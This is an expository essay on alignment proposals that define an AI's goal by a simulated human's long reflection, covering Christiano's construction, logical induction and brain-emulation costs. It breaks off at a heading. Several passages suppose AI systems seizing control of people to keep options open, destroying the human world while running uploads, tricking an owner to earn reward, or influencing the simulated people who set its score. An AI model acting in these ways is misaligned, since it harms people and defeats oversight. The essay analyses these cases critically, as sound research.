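# Simulated-human thought experiments in AI alignment: a definition to reason about or a procedure to run

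## The proposal and the two ways to read it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. Part of the problem is specifying what that is. A very capable AI will pursue its goal as specified, including any errors and omissions, and nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Some researchers have proposed instead defining the AI's goal as whatever one human being would conclude after reflecting for a very long time with every resource they could ask for. This person would be a simulation, or at least a mathematical description of one.

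Such a proposal can be used as a definition or as a procedure. If it is used as a definition, the simulated human appears only in the statement of the AI's goal. The AI never has to run the simulation. It forms beliefs about what the person would conclude and acts on those beliefs. If the proposal is used as a procedure, a human team or the AI itself runs the simulation and acts on its output. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same sentence can describe both. The difference matters because an objection about the difficulty of simulating a brain, for example, can defeat a plan that needs the simulation but may be irrelevant to one that doesn't.

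### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "indirect normativity" to the general strategy of specifying an AI's goal by a process that would identify the right values. For example, EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes defining the goal as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. It contrasts this strategy with direct specification, in which the designers list the values themselves. Such a list is difficult to write, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out a second drawback: people have revised their values in light of new evidence and ideas, and an AI with a fixed copy of today's values could not follow those changes.

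The best-known earlier version is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described informally in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agree. Bostrom (2014) lists CEV among the candidates for a first-best solution but adds that it may be very difficult to implement. Part of the difficulty is that a programmer would need to know what "thought faster" does to a person and how much agreement is enough, and the informal description leaves both open.

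*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that the whole strategy only postpones the problem. Philosophers disagree about how to do ethics (by virtues, duties or consequences) as much as they disagree about its conclusions, so teaching an AI the right method is no easier than teaching it the right answers. This objection seems right about a scheme that writes a method into the AI. It is weaker against a scheme that names a person and lets them choose the method, although someone still has to choose the person and the conditions under which they think.

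### Christiano's construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal exactly by reference to a person. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote most of the essay while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and posted it on his blog in April 2012. He later said the definition should be precise enough to amount to code that would produce the answer if somebody ran it for a very, very long time. In the construction, U is the goal, H is a mathematical model of one human brain, and T is an idealised computer for H to work with.

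It starts from a recording. Researchers collect high-resolution data about a real person, for instance brain scans, or a log of what reached the person's senses and what they did in response. H is then the simplest mathematical system that would match those data, in the summary that *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives of the proposal. The word "simplest" carries a lot of weight here. Any finite recording fits endlessly many models, among them models that replay the recording faithfully and produce gibberish ever after. The hope is that the simplest model is one that goes on responding as the person would, in situations the recording never covered. If so, H is an upload, or emulation: a program that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour in enough detail to respond as that person would. (Whether simplicity really picks out the person is a serious question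 of its own.)

T sounds more exotic than H and is in fact the easy part to write down. Christiano needed only the input-output behaviour of a computer with no limits on memory or running time, and for that the textbook definition of a Turing machine would do, or a formal specification of the programming language Python with its memory limit removed. H sits at T as a person sits at a terminal, reading the display and typing. Schematically, if o₁, o₂, … are the successive displays and a₁, a₂, … are what H types, then

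aₜ = H(o₁, …, oₜ) and oₜ₊₁ = T(a₁, …, aₜ).

Each line follows from the lines before it, so H, T and the opening display mathematically determine the entire exchange, however long it runs and whether or not anyone ever computes it.

Specifying the proposal this precisely raises problems that don't come up in an informal version. If H types a program that never finishes, the display stays blank, the exchange stops, and U has no value. One could cut off every program after, say, a million years, but H will eventually want to run computations of any length, which rules out a fixed cut-off. A complete guarantee against hanging is impossible because no general method can tell which programs halt. Christiano's answer was that the designer should take care to make such a failure unlikely.

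H then works for as long as necessary. Early readers of the proposal worried that a person shut in a box for a hundred years with one moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that this picture leaves out T. A person with an unlimited computer would probably begin by building very pleasant surroundings, and then a community to share the work, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of whole worlds like Earth. The single brain only starts the process, and much of the reflection might take place in minds quite unlike it. This brings the proposal somewhat closer to CEV, which draws on everybody from the outset, but one person still decides whom to bring in. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers CEV for this reason, as the more democratic of the two.

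The last step turns the result into a goal. In the simplest version, H's community produces a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every way the world might go. U is that function. A U-maximizer is an AI that chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest score on U.

### A single number as the output

In Christiano's own, simpler version, the community outputs a single number, U, and the AI tries to make it high. U takes no description of the world as input, so it is a fixed quantity, like the ten-thousandth digit of pi. At first sight, trying to raise it makes no sense, because nothing anyone does can change it.

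With unlimited computing power, the community can find out how the AI behaves in the outside world, by simulating it or by reasoning about it, and can then set U as a score for that behaviour. U can therefore depend on the AI's own choice. If the AI does A, the AI that the community studies also does A, and U is the score the community gives to A. Similarly, anyone who knows what one calculator displays for a sum knows what another of the same model displays, even though no signal passes between them. The AI therefore compares E[U | A] with E[U | B], the values it expects U to have if it does A or B, and chooses the action with the higher value.

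That reasoning assumes an agent that takes this kind of dependence into account when it decides. The participants in the 2012 discussion mostly had in mind updateless decision theory, which was built for such cases. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says he has not yet ruled out handing decision theory over to an AI as well, but a U-maximizer needs some working rule that connects its actions to U from the moment it starts, so the scheme can't delegate all of it.

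One reason to prefer a number is that nobody has to decide beforehand what a utility function should take as input (states of the world, whole histories, or something nobody has thought of yet). Another is that the simulated people can steer the AI in detail by scoring everything it does, and can even reward it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. But the proposal more or less assumes that one real number can represent all the comparisons between outcomes that human values would call for, which isn't obvious.

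The number U also differs from an ordinary reward signal. *Superintelligence 21* draws the relevant contrast using the example of an owner who says "friendly" when the AI does well. An AI trained by reward might come to care about hearing the word, and would then trick the owner into saying it. An AI that treats the word as evidence about something hidden gains nothing from the trick, which only makes its evidence less reliable. U is hidden in this sense, because no button or memory cell holds its value for the AI to seize. The AI might still find ways to influence the simulated people who set that value.

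### What Christiano claimed for it

In the abstract, Christiano says he does not consider the construction an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. To his knowledge, however, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet what he calls the "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without caveats or restrictions does not obviously lead to terrible consequences. When he announced the essay, he told readers more bluntly that they would not want to run an AI with these values.

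The two statements are compatible because "not obviously terrible" is a much lower standard than "good". Most goals that anyone can state with full precision still fail to meet it. Maximising the number of paperclips, for example, is an exact goal, but it would be catastrophic if a powerful optimiser pursued it. Christiano thought he had gained a fixed target for criticism. Critics of U can identify what goes wrong in H, T or the output rule, whereas critics of CEV could always be told that they had misunderstood it.

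He also had a practical motive. If a catastrophe from AI is a real threat, people now should work on preventing it and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to H, who has virtually unlimited time.

### Defining an answer and computing it

Christiano meant U as a definition. He wrote that a U-maximizer cannot understand the exact form of U but can still have well-founded beliefs about U and about which actions are good according to it. If people today strongly suspect that H would condemn torture, an AI that reasons at least as well as they do can suspect it too, and refrain. *Superintelligence 21* compares such an AI to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. That person has a definite aim but doesn't know its content, and the sensible course is to act on a best guess while finding out more.

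*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* offers the number of primes below 2^(2^100) as a mathematical comparison. Anyone who knows what a prime is can understand the phrase, and it specifies exactly one whole number. But nobody will ever compute that number, because the known methods of exact counting need a number of steps that grows as a power of the bound, and the bound has about 3.8 × 10^29 decimal digits. No computer that could fit in the observable universe could complete that many steps.

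Mathematicians still know the number of primes below 2^(2^100) extremely well. By the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, the number of primes below x is roughly x / ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. For x = 1,000 the formula gives 145 and the true count is 168, so the estimate is 14 per cent too low. The shortfall is about 5 per cent at one billion and keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to 1 / ln x. For x = 2^(2^100), ln x is 2^100 × ln 2, or about 8.8 × 10^29. About one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers below x is therefore prime, and the formula is off by only about one part in 10^30.

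The theorem does not, however, help find the last digit of the count, or even whether the count is odd or even. How much one can know about a quantity that nobody can compute depends on what one wants to know about it. A U-maximizer needs the verdicts it relies on to be more like the size of the count, which can be estimated without an exact count, than like its last digit. Number theorists can also prove how far off their estimate might be, but a U-maximizer would have no such theorem about what a person concludes after a thousand years at an unlimited computer.

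People who first hear of these schemes often take them for procedures. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a post from April 2024, reports the usual reactions to QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a later design that defines the AI's goal by what a person would have answered if a recorded question had been different. People ask how an AI could run all those simulations, say that anyone with the technology could probably just upload some humans, or object that the process isn't computable. The post replies that the goal only has to point to human values, and that an AI with a very good model of the world will find a smarter way to work out what it points to than running the process. This correctly describes what the designers intend, but the claim that the AI will succeed is a prediction, which the post asserts more than it argues for.

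Someone could also deliberately use the idea as a procedure, by building an AI that runs a team of uploaded researchers for a set number of steps and then yields control to whatever they have decided. At least one participant in the 2012 discussion thought this a plausible plan. But nobody could run Christiano's construction as it stands, because T has no limits and no physical machine could find H by searching all candidate models for the simplest that fits. A runnable version would need a real emulation in place of H, a finite computer in place of T, and a deadline in place of "as long as the work needs". That program differs from the one that defines U and may well give a different answer.

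## The case for treating the simulated human as a definition

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader objected that it handed a hard problem to people and hardware that don't exist. The reader thought it could appeal only to a project with very little time but enormous computing power. Another participant replied that the plan doesn't need that much power. The person at the unlimited computer is part of a goal specification, which programmers could give to an AI that starts out on weak hardware and improves itself. The AI would reason about what the specified program would probably output, without having to run it.

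Chess programs work in a similar way. In principle, the best move in any position is the one that a search through every possible continuation would pick, but the full tree of moves and replies is far too large to build. Chess programs estimate the result by searching a small part of the tree and applying rules of thumb to the positions they reach. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that programmers still need the idea of the full tree, because without it they could hardly justify confidence in a rule of thumb. U corresponds to the full tree, but estimates of U are harder to check. A chess programmer can test a rule of thumb by playing games and counting the wins, whereas nobody will ever see the true value of U to compare it with the AI's estimate.

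### What a U-maximizer can believe about U

Christiano's argument about torture assumes that the AI can do any reasoning that people can, and so can share their suspicion that H would condemn it. The argument applies equally to any other judgement that people can already make with confidence about what a decent person would conclude after long thought. If the argument succeeds, the AI should do at least as well as people would if they acted on their own best guesses about H, and better where it has more evidence or reasons more carefully. The argument doesn't help with questions where people have no idea what H would conclude. For those questions, the AI needs a sensible way to act while it is unsure.

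The weak point is the premise that the AI can do all the reasoning that people can do. Critics doubted that an AI could get from a formula full of brain data to a usable picture of a human being, and one of them made the objection stronger by replacing the data with a cryptographic hash. Christiano replied that the AI only has to realise roughly what the definition describes, which is that H behaves like a particular human who is trying to work out what should happen. The AI can then use real people as evidence about U, because they have good predictive models of one another, which it can borrow by watching or asking them. He acknowledged that this assumes the process works, and works for the reasons its designers believe it does.

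Christiano's argument doesn't guarantee that the AI would take only provably friendly actions. One reader expected that guarantee because they took "reasoning about U" to mean proving theorems about it. Nobody can prove that H would condemn torture, and people who feel sure of it rely on their experience of other people. An AI in the same position needs degrees of belief about the output of a program it hasn't run. Textbook probability theory doesn't allow such beliefs, so this is a technical problem.

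### Uncertainty about facts that mathematics has already fixed

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate logical uncertainty with a box that has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. An elaborate contraption inside carries the ball from one end to the other. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and probability theory handles this well. But someone with complete drawings of the contraption may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the workings are too complicated to follow. This second person's uncertainty is logical, because they have all the relevant facts and are unsure only of what follows from them. Standard probability theory excludes this kind of uncertainty by treating every reasoner as logically omniscient, which means knowing all the logical consequences of any hypothesis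 they consider.

Logical omniscience follows from one of the theory's most basic rules, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show with a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose for the moment that φ is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is true as well, as a matter of mathematics. The rule is that if A implies B, then

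Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B),

so φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Its probability is therefore 1. If φ is false, the same steps applied to "not φ" show that its probability is 0. In neither case may a perfectly rational reasoner give φ a probability of 0.1, which is what almost anyone would say who hadn't looked the digit up.

The same steps apply if φ is the claim that H's community outputs a number above one half. Since the definition of U fixes that number, a reasoner who followed the textbook rules would have to assign the claim 1 or 0, and only a reasoner who already knew the answer could tell which. An AI that is unsure about U must therefore break the rules, and the question is whether it can do so in a principled way.

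One way is to suspend the rule about A and B until someone has proved that A implies B. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version in which the reasoner treats any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences as possible until it finds a contradiction. This allows the reasoner to be uncertain about φ, but it doesn't determine how uncertain, because before there is a proof the rules allow a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

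They point out that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, such as predicting where a plan will lead or what a piece of software will do. A U-maximizer therefore needs an ability that other capable AIs also need, but it has to be unusually good at a hard version of the task. Predicting a person with an unlimited computer and unlimited time is much more like predicting an AI general who has to run an entire war than like checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement.

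A reasoner can't work out in advance everything a smarter agent will do, since a reasoner who could do that would be just as smart. It has to reason abstractly, for example from what the agent is trying to achieve. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and list it as an unsolved problem. Any AI that designs its own successors faces the same problem. This helps Christiano's case somewhat, because if such AIs turn out to be possible and reliable, they will already have part of the skill the definition requires.

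### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a principled way to choose the probabilities. They imagine a reasoner who assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a slow mechanical process produces proofs. Each probability is also the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence 50 per cent, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents.

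A reasoner with foolish beliefs loses money in this market. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof has appeared, every share pays a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader risked only the price of the shares bought before the proof appeared. A trader exploits the market if their possible losses have a fixed limit but their possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit, provided that traders use strategies computable in polynomial time (the number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n).

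The main theorem is that logical inductors exist and that a computer can calculate their prices. The construction uses two programs. The first combines a growing list of traders into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. The second takes the large trader's strategy for that day and finds prices at which it can make almost no profit. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the large trader could too, and the second program prevents that.

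Many good properties follow from this one requirement. The most relevant to U concerns long lists of provable sentences. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be such a list, and suppose that a fast program can write the sentences down, however hard they are to prove. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability that the inductor gives to the nth sentence on day n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Eventually, the inductor assigns each new sentence a probability near 1 almost as soon as it appears on the list, even if the proof takes vastly longer to arrive. Otherwise the price would repeatedly fall short of a dollar by some fixed amount, and a trader could profit indefinitely by buying shares and waiting for the proofs.

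Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to a program that nobody has time to run. The program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and its running time grows rapidly with n. For any particular n, running the program would prove that the output is one of these three. If that takes until day f(n), the inductor will still become confident of it by day n, f(n) − n days earlier, and this lead can grow without limit. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he could check them.

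An AI might learn about H in a similar way. It could study short reflections on easy questions, where it can check the answer, and notice that the person never comes to approve of torture. It could then expect the same of longer reflections that it can't check. The theorem supports that expectation only if the pattern continues. If people reliably change their minds about torture after ten thousand years with an unlimited computer, a record of shorter reflections will mislead the AI, and a logical inductor would need examples of the long ones to learn otherwise.

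Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor assigns probabilities that match frequencies. If the late digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to give about 10 per cent to the claim that a late digit is a 7. It is also well calibrated in the long run: of the sentences to which it gives 80 per cent, roughly 80 per cent are true, at least where that frequency converges. It also learns that the same program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so its probabilities for those two claims add up to no more than 1 even before it has determined which is true.

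Some questions about U may have no proof either way. For instance, the exchange between H and T may go on for ever without anyone being able to prove it. *Logical Induction* covers such cases too. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a simpler market, in which shares paid out only when a proof appeared, would not, because its prices would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out, so an unprovable sentence can also have a reasonable probability. If an efficient method generates a series of programs that never halt, the inductor at least learns not to expect them to halt even within a very long time.

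### What the theorem leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their algorithm wastes computing resources, and most of its good properties hold only in the long run. The result about long lists of provable sentences allows the inductor any finite number of mistakes, with no limit on how long it takes to stop making them.

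There can't be a general timetable either. Suppose a computer could calculate, for every provable sentence and every level of confidence, a day after which the inductor would always be at least that confident. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, since a provable sentence would never miss one and the inductor never approaches certainty about an unprovable sentence. But no program can decide provability in general for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no computer can calculate such a timetable. If a U-maximizer needs to know by Friday what H thinks about one hard question, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its probability will be any good by then.

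The inductor also can't focus on the few claims that matter for a decision, and instead assigns probabilities to everything. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability to focus among the things that a full theory of logical uncertainty should provide but theirs does not.

The theorem therefore supports only part of Christiano's argument. It shows that a computer can have beliefs about the output of a program that has not been run, and that these beliefs can meet a demanding standard. This answers the objection that such beliefs are incoherent or arbitrary. But the theorem gives very little evidence about whether any AI that people could build would have good beliefs about one particular person's thousand-year reflection.

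### Acting on an uncertain verdict

Even if the AI has reasonable probabilities, it must act before it knows the answer. Christiano expects that such an AI "will behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty".

A valley would make a good reservoir. Outcome A is to dam and flood the valley, and outcome B is to protect it permanently. The AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the simulated subject (the hypothetical person whose reflection fixes the goal) favouring A, and 0.4 to their favouring B. Committing to the outcome the subject favours scores 1, and committing to the other scores 0.2. The AI can also wait, which keeps both outcomes open and scores 0.8 whichever the subject favours.

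| Action | Score if the subject favours A (probability 0.6) | Score if the subject favours B (probability 0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Commit to B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Keep both open | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 for B. The AI leaves the valley alone, even though it thinks the subject would probably want the dam. It reaches this decision without running the simulation or evaluating U.

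Different numbers would reverse the decision. If p is the probability that the subject favours A, committing to A has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8p, which exceeds the 0.8 for keeping both outcomes open once p is above 0.75. By symmetry, the AI commits to B once p is below 0.25. At p = 0.6, the AI builds the dam if keeping both outcomes open scores less than 0.68. If each year without a reservoir took 0.02 off that score and the AI learned nothing new, the two options would be level after six years and the AI would build in the seventh. It would also build at once if the wrong commitment scored above 0.5 instead of 0.2.

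More generally, let w be the score of a wrong commitment and k the score of keeping both outcomes open. The AI commits to A when

p > (k − w) / (1 − w).

With w = 0.2 and k = 0.8, this gives 0.75 again. If a wrong commitment would be a disaster, with w = −10, the threshold rises to 10.8 / 11, or about 98 per cent. The AI is therefore most cautious where a mistake would be worst, without a separate rule for caution.

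Waiting is even more attractive if the AI expects to understand the subject better later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists, among the properties of a logical inductor, strong trust in its own reasoning process. An AI with this property would expect further thought to improve its estimate of p. In the example, learning the subject's verdict for certain would raise the expected score from 0.8 to 1, which gives the AI a reason to investigate, and perhaps to run some of the simulation.

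The calculation can go wrong if the AI's estimates are wrong. The AI has to estimate the scores as well as p, because both depend on what the subject would conclude. An AI that was wrongly 95 per cent sure of A would flood the valley. Keeping options open can also do more harm than leaving a valley alone does. A powerful AI could preserve its options by taking control of everyone who might interfere with them. The subject would presumably score that far below 0.8, but the AI has to realise this before it acts. Christiano's argument about torture applies again, since people can already see that the plan is bad.

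### Work that can wait

If this kind of reasoning works, designers can leave many philosophical questions unsettled when they build the AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano applies the idea to decision theory itself. Suppose the designers define U(w) as how good they would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. To evaluate an action a, the AI then needs the expected value of U(w) given that it does a. That requires an account of what the world would be like if the AI did something else, which decision theorists dispute, and a probability distribution over possible worlds, for which there is no agreed choice.

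Christiano suggests defining a different function, U′(a), as how good the designers would judge the action a to be after the same idealised reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. The people doing the reflecting decide what it means to do a and which worlds to consider. Christiano also thinks U′ may be easier to define than U, because possible worlds are vast and someone might have to become a very different person to judge them, whereas actions are closer to ordinary experience.

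Christiano argues that U′ only has to be as wise as the AI itself, so the reflecting person doesn't have to foresee every consequence of every action. If an action would have a wonderful effect in a hundred years, but the AI can't anticipate that the person would approve of it for that reason, the person's approval doesn't affect what the AI does.

Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat, but he thinks the feeling is an illusion, because under any definition the AI still has to solve the hard computational problem of estimating how good its actions are. The designers only avoid committing permanently to a philosophical theory that turns out to be wrong. This seems right, although the AI still needs a working decision rule from the start, and a participant in the 2012 discussion observed that any such starting principles must also allow fundamental correction later. Christiano has a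 related doubt about whether maximising U′ would work as well as maximising expected utility. A very capable AI is unlikely to simply score each action and take the best, since it also has to decide how to allocate its thinking. Maximising expected utility might be the rule that coordinates such a system, and it isn't clear that U′ could replace it.

Treating the simulated human as a definition also requires much less engineering. To run the simulation, a team must first build a working emulation of a human brain and find the hardware for a very long run, and it has no verdict to act on until the run ends. A team using the definition can start as soon as it has an AI able to reason about people. The AI's first beliefs about U may be rough, but it can act on them immediately and improve them as it learns. Christiano's version still needs detailed recordings of a real person, because the definition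 has to identify someone, but nobody has to turn those recordings into a running emulation.

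## The case for running the simulation, and what it would take

A team that runs the simulation gets the subject's verdict and a record of how the subject reached it, and can repeat the run. If the team instead relies on its AI's report that the subject would want the valley flooded, it can ask for reasons and look for mistakes in them, but it can't compare the report with the verdict itself.

### Checking a computed answer

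Suppose a team has a working emulation of one person and a computer fast enough to take that person through a long reflection. The team can save the emulation's state every simulated day. If the person recommends something startling, such as that humanity should stop having children, the team can find the week they changed their mind, read what persuaded them, and restart from the day before they read it, this time adding a counterargument. An AI that only predicts the person could also explain the change of mind, but that explanation would itself be a prediction, and the team would have nothing to check it against.

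Repeated runs test whether the verdict depends on chance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. Tiny disturbances can therefore make two runs of the same brain diverge, although each stays within the range of what the person might have done. If the verdict changes with this noise, it isn't much of a considered judgement. If twenty runs with different noise all produce the same verdict, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 14 per cent of runs would produce a different one, because at that rate the chance of twenty matching verdicts is only 0.86^20, or about 5 per cent.

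The team can also run the simulation with different people. If a devout Catholic and a lifelong utilitarian reach the same conclusion after a thousand years, the conclusion probably doesn't depend much on who was simulated. An AI could also predict what several people would conclude, but one wrong idea about how people reason would distort all of its predictions in the same direction, so their agreement would mean little.

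Running a brain also requires less understanding than predicting one. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which they change. It doesn't need an explanation of how those parts produce intelligence, let alone values. Nobody has to trust an AI's picture of human nature, because the person does the thinking. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) grants that an emulated human would be aligned or mostly aligned "in a sense", although it warns that such a person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions providing a "ground-truth" for human values as a possible long-term use of emulations, though it is mainly about whether they could reduce risks while superintelligent AI is being developed.

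The value of these checks depends on what the team may do after reading the verdict. If it can reject any verdict it dislikes, the decision still rests on the team's present judgement, which the long reflection was supposed to improve. If it can't reject any verdict, it can't act on a fault that the checks reveal. The sensible compromise is to discard runs for faults in the process (the emulation broke down, or one copy seized control of the others) and to accept conclusions that are only unwelcome. But an unwelcome conclusion can look like a fault in the process. A slave trader in 1700, for example, might well have decided that his emulation had broken down if it came to want abolition.

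### An AI that yields control after N cycles

A participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal suggested a version in which nobody outside the simulation reads the verdict before it takes effect. The designers build an AI whose only aim is to put the world under the control of whatever a certain program has become after N cycles. The program contains a team of uploaded researchers and a workspace, and the researchers use the N cycles to figure out what a safe and beneficial AI would be and to design one.

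The participant meant this for a world in which ordinary emulation doesn't exist yet, so the AI would have to produce the uploads as well as run them. The proposal is appealing because the designers only need to specify the transfer of control and can leave every question about human values to the team inside. They can also work on pointing the AI at the program's output separately from arranging the program so that its output is good. For the second task, the participant advised against elaborate engineering. The uploads are there to do basic philosophy that nobody yet knows how to do, so the safeguards should mostly keep the research healthy and stop the researchers from building a dangerous AI inside the simulation.

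The plan's enormous drawback is that until the N cycles are over, the AI's goal doesn't refer to anybody outside the simulation. The AI needs hardware, electricity and protection from interference, and it has no reason to spare people who stand in the way. The plan's author admitted that the AI might begin by destroying the rest of the human world, but still thought the plan could succeed in the end if the uploads were certain to receive control afterwards.

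That is a strange thing to count as success, since the uploads might then inherit a world with no one else in it. One fix is to tell the AI to leave people alone during the run, but this requires a definition of leaving people alone that a powerful AI can't satisfy in some horrible way, and writing definitions like that is the problem the uploads were meant to solve. The author thought making the plan safe would probably be as hard as building a safe AI.

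Christiano replied that an AI of this kind seemed hard to define, and even harder to imagine existing. It is unclear, for instance, whether an AI has yielded control if it obeys every order but could take over again at any time. He added that the same line of thought had led him to his own proposal, which he regarded as the default way to implement it. A U-maximizer has beliefs about the verdict from the start, so it may have a reason to protect people before anyone runs a simulation.

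The simulation runs for a fixed number of cycles, N, so if the researchers need N + 1, the AI acts on an unfinished plan. The designers could let the researchers ask for more time, but a longer run prolongs the period in which the AI has no reason to care about anyone outside the simulation.

A more cautious team could leave out the AI and run the uploads on its own hardware, then read what they produce and decide what to do with it. It could also use the uploads as parts of a larger system with many safety checks. Either arrangement removes the AI that might wreck the world, but the team then has to obtain the uploads itself.

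### A city on the moon

The reader who complained in 2012 that the people and the hardware don't exist had this sort of plan in mind. They called it superficial to solve a problem by creating an army of uploads to solve it for you, and compared it to building a city on the moon to work on global warming. They thought researchers with ordinary bodies should do the work, starting now. Computers would help, and the work might end in a large calculation that used everything known about human genes, brains and culture. But they objected to planning for researchers to upload themselves first and then work out the rest.

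This contains two objections, and both apply only to using the thought experiment as a procedure to run. The first is that emulation doesn't exist, which is a question of fact and timing. The second is that emulation is harder than the problem it is supposed to solve, just as anyone able to build a city on the moon could more easily have dealt with the climate from Earth.

The second complaint assumes that emulation is harder than working out how to live, which isn't obvious. Sandberg and Bostrom describe emulation as a formidable problem, but one with a fairly well-defined goal towards which people can measure their progress. Philosophers have argued about how to live for some 2,500 years and have no comparable measure. Emulation might be worth the effort if uploads could do a century of philosophy in a year. At the speed of ordinary people, they would save no time, and living philosophers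 could do the same work without the equipment. The plan therefore needs emulations that run much faster than real brains.

### The computing bill for a century of thought

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a human brain in real time at various levels of detail. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap found a consensus around three of these levels. The coarsest treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires pulses. The next divides neurons into compartments and tracks their voltages and ion channels. The finest also tracks the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment, which means updating about 10^18 quantities 10,000 times a second. At 1,000 operations per update, that comes to 10^25 operations a second.

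A hundred years is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations, and newer models may have required more.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Operations for 100 years | Multiple of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple firing units | 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^27 | about 6 |
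| Voltages and ion channels | 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^31 | about 60,000 |
| Chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^34 | about 60 million |

At the coarsest level, the claim that the hardware doesn't exist is therefore nearly out of date. If only the number of operations mattered, a company that could finish the training run in three months could simulate the century in about nineteen months. (The inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list for this level multiply to 10^19 operations a second, so the simulation may need closer to 60 times as many operations as the training run.) The finer levels are far beyond existing hardware, and simulating a team of ten people would take ten times as many operations at any level.

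The machine must also compute a simulated life in order, whereas a company can train a model on many examples at once. The coarsest level takes 1,000 time steps for each simulated second, or 3.2 × 10^12 steps for the century. To finish in one year, the machine must complete each step in ten microseconds, during which light travels three kilometres. The next level takes ten times as many steps, leaving one microsecond for each, in which light travels 300 metres. Signals in a real brain also take time to travel, so distant parts of the machine needn't exchange data at every step, but extra processors don't remove the limit on time per step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that memory and the connections between processors already limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

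The level that would take a feasible amount of compute is also the least likely to be detailed enough. The procedure has to simulate a particular person, chosen because others trust their judgement, not just any working human brain. John Fiala, who introduced this hierarchy of levels at the workshop, thought the coarsest of the three was the minimum needed to capture an individual, and that a full emulation probably needed the finest level or one finer still. Other participants put the minimum for an individual at the middle level, where simulating a century would take as much compute as 60,000 training runs.

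These figures are very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second. Simulating a brain for a century would take almost no computation by current standards at the low end, and 3.2 × 10^37 operations at the high end. But some of the lowest estimates come from scaling up the retina's computation, which is a poor guide to what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

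None of these figures includes T, the unlimited computer in Christiano's construction. He imagined that H might use T to reconstruct people from simulations of whole worlds like Earth. Simulating eight billion brains for one century, at the coarsest level, would take 2.6 × 10^37 operations, or about fifty billion of the training runs, not counting the rest of the world or all of history before it. Even that simulation would need only a finite amount of computation, and no amount of money could buy a computer without limits. A real run would use an ordinary large computer instead, so much of what Christiano expected H to do would have to be scaled down.

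### What scientists can map so far

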